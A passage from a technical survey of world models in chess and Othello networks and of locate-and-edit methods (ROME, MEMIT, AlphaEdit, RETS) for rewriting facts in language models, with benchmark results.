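Legal-move rates on human games can also overstate a network's reliability. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained chess networks on various collections of games and played each against a program that chooses legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. Larger collections made the networks more reliable. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of contests, while one trained on 16 million Lichess games did so in just under 40%. When the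 contests began with 30 random moves by each player, the Lichess network made an illegal move in 86% of them. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it had seemed reliable because it tended to steer games into familiar positions.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, found something similar in networks trained on human games to output the board. Accuracy on new human games largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, but larger networks still differed in accuracy on random games of the same length. A board that works well in human positions may therefore be less accurate in strange ones. The deletion test hardly checks for this, since it removes only one piece from positions in human games.

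Balogh and Jelasity conclude that, in most of their networks, the board a probe decodes has no causal role in choosing moves. They found that the activation changes that would most affect the probe's output were almost unrelated to those that would most affect the predicted move. But their probes read only the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect. A network may have finished using the board by then, so their finding doesn't rule out that the board representation in the middle layers affects the move.

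### Whether the new move is any good

The scores so far measure only whether the model's moves are legal, which is a weak test in chess. Suppose the deleted piece was a bishop that protected a knight. A model that had fully taken in the deletion would account for the lost protection when choosing a move, but a model that ignored it could still make a legal move, such as pushing a pawn on the other side of the board. The test shows that the model stops moving the missing piece and sometimes uses the empty square, but not whether the deletion also changes how it judges threats, defences and plans.

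One could test this by giving the altered board to a chess engine and measuring how much worse the edited model's move is than the best one. Karvonen scored only whether moves were legal, as did Davis and colleagues. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses an engine to evaluate moves after changing a chess transformer's activations, but it studies the skill level the network imitates and doesn't edit the board.

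Skill would complicate such a test, because a model trained on human games predicts what its players would do, including their mistakes. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the 16-layer model's win rate against Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. A probe for playing strength classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. Karvonen then added a vector for high skill, computed as the difference between average activations in strong and weak players' games, and the win rate rose to 43.2%. Much of the bad play came from imitating weak players rather than from losing track of the board. If a model played badly after a piece was deleted, a researcher would have to rule out such imitation before concluding that the deletion had failed to carry through.

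## How an Othello model gets from the board to its moves

When researchers edit Othello-GPT's activations to change one disc on the board they represent, the predicted moves usually fit the new board. This suggests that the network computes its moves from the board, but it doesn't show how, or whether the network always works this way. Several later studies examined the network's individual components to find out.

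Most studies support the two-step account, in which the early layers work out the board and the later layers use it to work out the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* places the switch between these steps at about layer 5 of the eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu (2023) found that a linear representation of the discs influences which move the model chooses.

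### Building the board from local rules

A person following a game would update the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need a layer for each move. A game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers, so it has to process many moves at once.

Finding the empty squares this way is easy because an occupied square stays occupied, so the network only has to gather the moves played so far. After the first attention block, a probe could already distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

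Colours are harder to compute because discs flip. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) proposes that attention copies each disc's colour from earlier positions in the game. Attention gives less weight to distant moves and more to moves that flipped the disc, so the copied colour is roughly the one the disc had after its last flip. Over 64,000 games, a simplified version of this mechanism matched the colours that the attention blocks wrote for 81.8% of occupied squares, so Maar calls it a rough approximation. If the proposal is broadly right, it supports the suggestion that attention undoes a single board edit.

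The network also has to register which discs the latest move has turned over. Research from 2024 suggested that it does so with many separate rules, each covering only a few squares. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of them:

*If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

This gives the right answer when B4 and C4 were mine and D4 was already yours, because the opponent's move then captures the two discs in between. But the rule doesn't check colours, so it will sometimes push the board the wrong way, and other parts of the network have to outweigh it. It also covers only these four squares, so the same kind of capture elsewhere needs another rule. From this example, the case study conjectures that the network builds its whole board by adding up many similar rules.

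Othello-GPT's earlier layers use local rules to compute a board, and later layers can rely on that board even if the computation is untidy. Researchers often call such a collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a world model, but that contrast can be misleading for Othello-GPT because its rules produce a board that the rest of the network can use.

A test by Maar counts against the simplest version of the local-rules account, in which a few dedicated neurons (single units of an MLP block) carry out each rule. Maar took rules that specify a line of discs to capture and the disc at its far end, and matched each rule to the neurons that were more active when it applied. For a given move, Maar kept the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If the matched neurons were enough to carry out the rules, the right discs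 should still have flipped.

The results were no better than after replacing every neuron, except in the later layers, where many neurons had matched and so were not replaced. Maar calls this mild evidence, because the test covered one family of rules and the code may have had a bug. The result would make sense if each flip depended on small contributions from many neurons.

### Checking the board for legal moves

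The neurons that turn the board into moves are easier to interpret. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream $x$ and, depending on the result, adds some amount of a fixed vector back to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, neuron $j$ computes

$$a_j = g(u_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

and adds $a_j v_j$ to the stream. Its input weights $u_j$ determine what it responds to, and its output weights $v_j$ determine what it does in response. The function $g$ is close to zero for negative inputs, so the constant $b_j$ can keep the neuron quiet until several conditions hold together.

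The blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a neuron in layer 5 that is strongly active when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's disc and F4 holds a disc of the player to move. Playing F2 would then trap the disc on F3, which is one way F2 can be a legal move, and the neuron's output raises the score of F2.

To find out how common such neurons are, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree predicts a quantity from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most four. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games and converted the paths that led to high activity into readable rules. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. A weighted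 sum of the same features predicted activation less accurately, which fits the idea that these neurons respond to combinations of squares.

The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, its performance fell sharply, especially if the neurons came from layers 5 and 6.

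They also tested whether the neurons do the specific jobs that the trees assign to them. For each playable square, they chose two lines of three squares that could make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one line, then compared positions containing only that line with positions containing only the other. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the centre of the board:

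| Effect on the move's probability | Line whose neurons were off | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The neurons clearly contribute to the rules their trees describe. But the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, and illegal moves almost never became more probable than the legal ones. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the network must detect the same lines.

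Some of the unexplained computation may take place in neurons that combine several features. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to separate these features in a network trained on 6×6 Othello. Zhang replaced each MLP block with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and the network remained almost as accurate. Decision trees described 58.1% of the new units almost perfectly in layer 0, but only 1.8% in layer 5. Some of this decline may reflect gaps in the list of board features that Zhang gave the trees, but it suggests that simple rules describe only part of what the later layers do.

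A board edit can work even if researchers can't interpret most of these neurons. When an edit adds the vector $\alpha w_{s,c}$ to put square $s$ into state $c$, the weighted sum in each neuron changes by

$$\alpha\,(u_j \cdot w_{s,c})$$

A neuron that depends on square $s$ responds immediately to a change in that square, whether its rule is simple or complicated, and other neurons hardly change. If F3 changes from yours to mine, the neuron described above stops promoting F2, and neurons whose rules require F3 to be mine can start promoting other moves. The researcher doesn't have to know which neurons depend on F3.

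This only works if the neurons share one board. If the network kept a second copy that the edit missed, some neurons would go on using the old colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests for a second copy. After layer 5, a linear probe decoded the squares with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then erased the directions that the probe used and trained a new probe on what was left, which was 33% accurate, no better than chance. A nonlinear copy could still exist, but because the edits succeed, the network probably doesn't rely on one much.

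### Legal moves before the full board

If Othello-GPT always finished computing the board before choosing moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes decoded all 64 squares correctly. They also converted the residual stream after each layer into move scores, and looked for the earliest layer at which the top-ranked moves were all legal. From about move 30, the correct moves often appeared first, increasingly so towards the end of the game. In a growing share of positions, the probes never decoded a fully correct board.

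A mistake on one square may not change the legal moves, so requiring a perfect board could be too strict. Nanda and colleagues tried two looser standards. One required only 90% of the squares to be right, and the other required only the squares that make each legal move playable to be right. Even then, the model often computed the legal moves before its board met the standard.

Late in the game, the network can predict legal moves fairly well without working out the full board. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move. The network can identify the empty squares in its first layer, so a simple check of the squares around them might often be enough to tell which moves are legal.

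These findings seem to conflict with the results of board edits on the same part of the game. After move 30, edits still cut the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. That couldn't have happened if the model had picked its moves using a shortcut that ignores disc colours.

Nanda and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the results. The network may contain several circuits for predicting moves, including simpler ones for the end of the game, or it may make a rough prediction in the early layers and use the board to refine it later. In both cases, the full board can still change the prediction after the correct moves first appear. Finding the layer where an answer first appears therefore isn't enough to identify which computation has the final influence on it.

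Another possibility is that the shortcuts themselves use parts of the board. A circuit that checks whether discs of one colour surround an empty square needs only those few squares, not all 64. Nanda and colleagues add their vector at every layer, so the edit would reach such a circuit too. Their results don't distinguish between these possibilities, but any of them would let a board edit change the predicted moves even when the network doesn't need the whole board.

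### Different games that reach the same board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for a world model without looking at activations. If a network relies on the board, it should allow the same future moves after any two games that reach the same board.

They argue that accuracy on the next move is a poor test of this. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the game and gives every column the same probability would predict a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

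Their compression test therefore takes two games that reach the same board, samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one game, and checks whether it also accepts them after the other. The network fails if it rejects any of them. Their distinction test takes two different boards and measures recall and precision. Recall is the share of continuations legal on only one board that the network also treats as legal on only that board. Precision is the share of continuations the network treats as legal on only one board that are in fact legal on only that board.

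They also sometimes replaced the predicted move with a random legal one, to test whether the networks could finish a game after such detours. The table compares the two networks that Li and colleagues trained. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction, recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
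| Legal games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, detours on 1% of moves | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Legal games, detours on 10% of moves | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The network trained on random games, the one researchers have edited successfully, passes nearly every test. The network trained on championship games plays legally until something unusual happens, and then it quickly fails.

Its compression score of zero may exaggerate the problem. The test counts a move as accepted if its probability is above 1%, and a network that imitates expert players could give a poor but legal move a probability just above 1% after one opening and just below it after another. This objection doesn't apply to the detour test, because an illegal move is a mistake whatever style of play the network imitates.

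Later studies reach different conclusions. Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models and concluded that the models learn both the board and how to play.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small sample of labelled games, and checked how the networks labelled other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 and one with no Othello training scored 0.708, so the Othello training had not helped.

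The networks were more likely to treat different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Mamba models, which have a different architecture, to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that the networks recover only enough of the board to predict the next move.

This is hard to reconcile with probes that decode more than 99% of squares, although the two methods test different things. A probe can read the middle layers, where the board is clearest. Further training may build mainly on what reaches the end of the network, after the later layers have turned the board into moves. The networks in the 2025 study may also have been weaker than Othello-GPT, since the paper gives their rate of legal predictions as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. Still, a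 board representation that works well for predicting the next move may be of little use to the same network on another task.

### Editing a state and editing a rule

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process that updates a board, together with a constraint on which moves are legal. The board changes after every move, but the update process and the constraint stay the same in every game. In Othello-GPT, the activations represent the board and the weights implement the rules.

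A board edit changes only the state. In the formula for a neuron, it changes $x$ and leaves $u_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$ as they were. All the neurons that detect legal moves then process the new board as usual, so the researcher never has to work out how the edit changes the legal moves. The edit carries through because the network already has neurons that compute legal moves from the board, and those neurons take their input from one place.

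Changing a rule would be much harder. Nobody has found a single place in Othello-GPT that represents diagonal captures in general. If the local-rules account is right, a researcher who wanted the network to play without diagonal captures would have to change the neurons that detect diagonal lines for each square separately. The early-layer rules that flip discs would need changing too, or the network would keep flipping discs that should stay as they are.

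The experiment that switched off the neurons for one line comes close to such an edit, because setting a neuron to zero on every input has the same effect as deleting its output weights. It weakened one way of making one move legal, usually without eliminating it, and had much less effect on the other line. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those for board edits, because it deleted part of a rule without trying to put a new one in place. But it shows that a change to part of a rule can stay local in the same network where a change to the board spreads. Chawla and colleagues did switch a network from one set of rules to another, but they could do so because training had already put both sets into its weights.

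A language model's weights hold the facts it learned in training, just as an Othello model's weights hold the rules of the game, so a fact is more like a rule than like a disc on the board. Much of the difference between the results of board edits and fact edits could therefore arise because a board edit changes a state, while a fact edit changes something closer to a rule.

The analogy is limited because a stored fact can also be an input to further reasoning. After a language model retrieves "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, later layers could use it to find the country, much as the later layers of Othello-GPT use a disc to find legal moves. Editing the city would then also change the country, if the model derives the country from the city and hasn't stored it separately.

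## Rewriting one fact in a language model's weights

To permanently change a language model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, a researcher has to change the model's weights. It is hard to find weights that matter for this fact and to change them without damaging other facts that depend on the same weights.

Researchers call these locate-and-edit methods. Most of them follow the pattern ROME set in 2022. An edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome illustrates ROME's steps.

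### Where the model recalls "Paris"

Meng and colleagues start with a technique they call causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model receives the ordinary prompt and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
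3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that activation carries information about the fact.

The size of the recovery is the indirect effect of the activation:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in this example), brought back 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks accounted for most of the effect at this token, with a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. The effect was also strong at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to give its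 answer there.

The researchers concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the Eiffel Tower while the model processes "Tower", and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. The computation at "Tower" cannot use the later words "is located in", so the MLP blocks have to supply facts about the tower without any information about which one is needed.

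### One key and one value

An MLP block contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the block's input into a vector $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the vector $v$ that the block adds to the residual stream:

$$v = Wk$$

Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The key $k$ identifies the subject, and the value $v$ contains what the block has learned about it. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) To edit the Eiffel Tower's location, ROME needs the tower's key and a new value that leads the model to predict "Rome".

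The key varies slightly with the text before the subject. ROME therefore places 50 short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$, records the key at the subject's last token each time, and takes the average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Gradient descent then finds the new value. The researcher replaces the block's output at "Tower" with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ to reduce this loss:

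$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, and $P$ gives them without it. The first term falls as the new object $o^*$, "Rome", becomes a more probable continuation of the prompt $p$. The second term measures how much $z$ shifts the model's predictions on another prompt $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a", and is included so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The vector with the lowest loss is $v_*$.

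So far ROME has only edited an activation, much like the gradient method for flipping a disc. The next step is to change $W$ so that the block produces $v_*$ by itself.

### The rank-one update

ROME replaces $W$ with a new matrix $\hat{W}$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the value that the edit requires minus the value that the old matrix gives. $C$ is the key covariance, $KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys of other text. It measures how strongly that text uses each direction in the space of keys, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. $C^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\top$ turns a column into a row. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

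Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the block's output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction equals 1 for the Eiffel Tower's own key and should be close to 0 for everything else. Suppose keys had only two numbers, the tower's key was $(1, 1)$, and another subject's key was $(1, 0)$. Without $C$, the other subject would receive half of the change. Now suppose ordinary text uses the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The fraction drops to $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%. The covariance moves the edit towards directions that other text rarely uses, but it can't remove the overlap entirely, which is one reason edits disturb other facts.

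### CounterFact

Some earlier tests of editing used new facts to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability. To test harder cases, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that start with low scores compared with the true ones. Each record includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which share the original object. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the Louvre is a suitable neighbour because it is also in Paris, and the edited model should still place it there.

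The recall score is the percentage of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the original prompt. The paraphrase score applies the same test to the reworded prompts. For neighbours, the old object must instead remain more probable than the new one. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning, which here means ordinary training of one layer on the new statement.

| Model | Recall | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
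|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning taught GPT-J the new facts but ruined most of its answers about neighbouring subjects. ROME also taught it the new facts but lowered its score on those answers by only about 4 points, and this combination made the method famous. ROME's edits also affected longer text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he worked with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. The vaccine was not part of the edit, and Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will make up plausible details.

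These scores are easy to achieve, because the model only has to give "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", even if neither is its first choice. Meng and colleagues also report that in GPT-2 XL the new object's probability exceeded the old object's by 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt, but by only 62.7 on paraphrases. Rewording the prompt therefore weakened the edited facts much more than the paraphrase score of 96.4 would suggest.

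### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues had some evidence for this choice, since edits worked best on average at the layers with the largest average tracing effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same holds for individual facts.

Hase et al. (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that researchers usually edit. If tracing showed where to edit, a fact with a strong effect at some layer should be easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation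 in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this figure only to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded so often that there were few failures for tracing to predict. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so much of that 94.7% probably comes from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured success on paraphrases and neighbours. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, where one would expect the fact's location to matter. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

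Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where the activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can best alter the output. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that the two places can differ because an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream.

If ROME overrides a fact, the old version may still be in the weights, and a prompt that retrieves it in another way could make the model give the old answer. That would make a fact edit rather unlike a board edit, since Othello-GPT seems to have no second copy of the board for its later layers to use.

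### Thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time, and the damage builds up when a researcher applies it repeatedly to the same model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it worked well for 10 edits to GPT-J but was already getting worse at 32. Their own method, MEMIT, changes many facts together. For one layer, the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

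The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the facts to edit. Each column of $R$ is the value needed for one of those facts minus the value the old matrix gives. $C_0$ is again the key covariance, multiplied by a constant that sets the weight of the old facts. ROME forces the new pair to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts, so each fact may fit only approximately.

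MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), on the idea that several small changes do less harm than one large one. For the Eiffel Tower, it first finds a change to the residual stream at "Tower", after layer 8, that makes the model predict "Rome". It then edits layer 3 to supply about a sixth of that change, recomputes the activations, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing. It continues layer by layer until layer 8 supplies the rest.

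After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for recall, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighbours. ROME scored about 50 on all three, which is chance level.

MEMIT made those 10,000 edits at once. In practice, facts change at different times, so an editing method also has to work on a model it has already edited. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied single edits one after another. The models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then broke down. With MEMIT, the gradual phase lasted much longer than with ROME, and a single edit was less likely to ruin the model.

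### Keeping the update away from other facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tackle the damage by restricting which directions an update may use. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the collected facts use that direction. AlphaEdit discards every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and builds a projection matrix $P$ from the rest. Multiplying an update $\Delta$ by $P$ removes the parts that would act on the discarded directions, so that

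$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

The block then gives almost the same output as before for each of the collected facts, however large the update. AlphaEdit also adds a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. In the example with two-number keys, where the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, a cut-off between them would remove the heavily used first direction and leave only the second for the edit.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the projection also weakens an edit whose own key lies largely in the heavily used directions.

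The table gives CounterFact scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after 2,000 edits in successive batches. The last row comes from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), which repeated the experiment with the original code.

| Llama 3 (8B) | Recall | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
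| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit, repeated in 2026 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of the three, but its score for neighbours still fell by more than 20 points. Its guarantee covers only the facts whose keys went into $K_0$, and holds only approximately even for those. The keys of other subjects may lie partly in the directions the projection leaves free.

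The projection may not fully explain AlphaEdit's results either. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave eight other editors the same protection for earlier edits as AlphaEdit. With that change, MEMIT produced the new object for 98.2% of 2,000 CounterFact edits, slightly more than AlphaEdit's 95.6%. They used a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions and required an exact match, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, the results suggest that much of MEMIT's poor recall in the table came from how it treated earlier edits. All nine editors scored between 95.6% and 98.4%, so recall hardly distinguishes current methods any more.

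Suresh and Hariharan extended the sequence to 10,000 edits and found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 but deteriorated after about 5,000. Results were uneven on newer model families, whose internal design differs from what the method assumes. On the Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, AlphaEdit reached 91.7 for recall but lowered the score for neighbours from 85.1 to 60.0. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at general language tasks and at refusing unsafe requests.

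### Other names and the reverse question

High paraphrase scores on CounterFact reflect only some kinds of rewording. Hase and colleagues note that the dataset's paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject. The words around it change, often because an unrelated sentence is placed in front. A typical paraphrase opens with the end of a sentence about somebody else and continues with "Autonomous University of Madrid is located in".

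ROME computes its key from the subject's tokens, so a prompt about "the Iron Lady", a nickname for the Eiffel Tower, gives the MLP block a different key. The edit affects that prompt only to the extent that the two keys overlap. In an informal test on GPT-2, an edit to the origin of "cheese" had no effect on prompts about "fromage", the French word, although it changed the answers for some named cheeses. A ROME edit applies to a region in the space of keys, which may not match the concept the researcher meant to edit.

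Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues give the example of Seattle's Space Needle. Editing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer when the prompt begins with Seattle and asks for the landmark. Likewise, the prompt "The most famous tower in Rome is the" doesn't contain "Eiffel Tower", so we wouldn't expect the model to compute the edited key. MEMIT has the same limitation. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues say that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate treatment. The editing methods may not be the only cause, since the unedited model may also store the two directions separately.

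### Britain in place of a wife

An edited fact can also influence answers it shouldn't affect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Relation Also Knows*. After ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship from German to British, the model answers a question about his wife with something connected with Britain.

CounterFact didn't test for this, because its neighbouring prompts keep the relation and change the subject. Liu, Liu and colleagues added prompts that keep the subject and change the relation, using facts that the unedited model got right. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL ranked the right answer above the newly inserted object (something like "Britain") in only 41.1% of cases, and GPT-J did so in 48.5%.

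This happens because ROME makes its edit at the last token of the subject, before the model has processed the relation. The edited block therefore adds the same value whether the rest of the prompt is about citizenship or marriage. Later layers have to select what is relevant from that value, which gradient descent has optimized so that it strongly favors the new object. The term in ROME's loss that protects the model's predictions for "The Eiffel Tower is a" evidently doesn't prevent this.

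RETS, an editor from Liu, Liu and colleagues, instead changes a later layer at the last token of the relation, when the model has processed both it and the subject. An extra constraint keeps the edit from changing facts about other subjects.

| Model | Other facts kept, ROME | Other facts kept, RETS | Paraphrases, ROME | Paraphrases, RETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41.1 | 78.5 | 96.4 | 71.5 |
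| GPT-J | 48.5 | 83.3 | 99.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 53.6 | 83.1 | 93.4 | 74.6 |

RETS kept far more of the subject's other facts, but it scored about 20 to 25 points lower on paraphrases and did somewhat worse on neighbouring subjects. An edit tied to the subject works for many wordings but also affects answers it should leave unchanged. Tying the edit to the relation makes it more selective but more likely to fail when the question is reworded.

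### "Is" and "is not"

If an edit mostly links a subject to a new object, the words between them may have little effect on the model's answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this with negation. In one example, they change the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, then ask the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". "English" would be a wrong completion, because the edit made English her native language.

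They also reversed the experiment by editing the model with the statement that her language is not English and then asking what her language is. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the new object on four datasets after AlphaEdit's edits.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
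| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

Higher numbers are better in the first column of results and worse in the other two. On CounterFact, the edited model output "English" or its equivalent nearly three-quarters of the time on prompts where that was the one answer it should have avoided. Even an edit that negated a claim usually made the model produce that claim.

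On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited models gave the new object in only 4 to 8% of the "is not" prompts, which doesn't support Liu, Xu and colleagues' claim that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets. It is also hard to tell how much of the failure comes from editing, because a model that would complete the negated prompt with "French" before any edit already has trouble with negation. The fairest comparison would be with the unedited model's answers to the same prompts.

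Their other test avoids negation by asking the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. After editing with each of nine editors, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced the new object for 65.0 to 93.5% of CounterFact prompts. It judged the same facts with only 27.0 to 37.3% accuracy, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The edits had made the new object a likely continuation of the prompt, but in most cases the model still didn't label the completed sentence as true.

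## Testing what follows from a rewritten fact

The CounterFact scores measure whether an edited model repeats a new fact and leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. Two 2023 benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test whether the model also changes its answers to questions that depend on the new fact.

### Giving Prince a brother

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits from 4,000 edits. Half insert facts recently added to Wikidata. The other half insert false facts, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit comes with questions about up to six kinds of consequence. The researchers illustrate these with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

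| Kind of consequence | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
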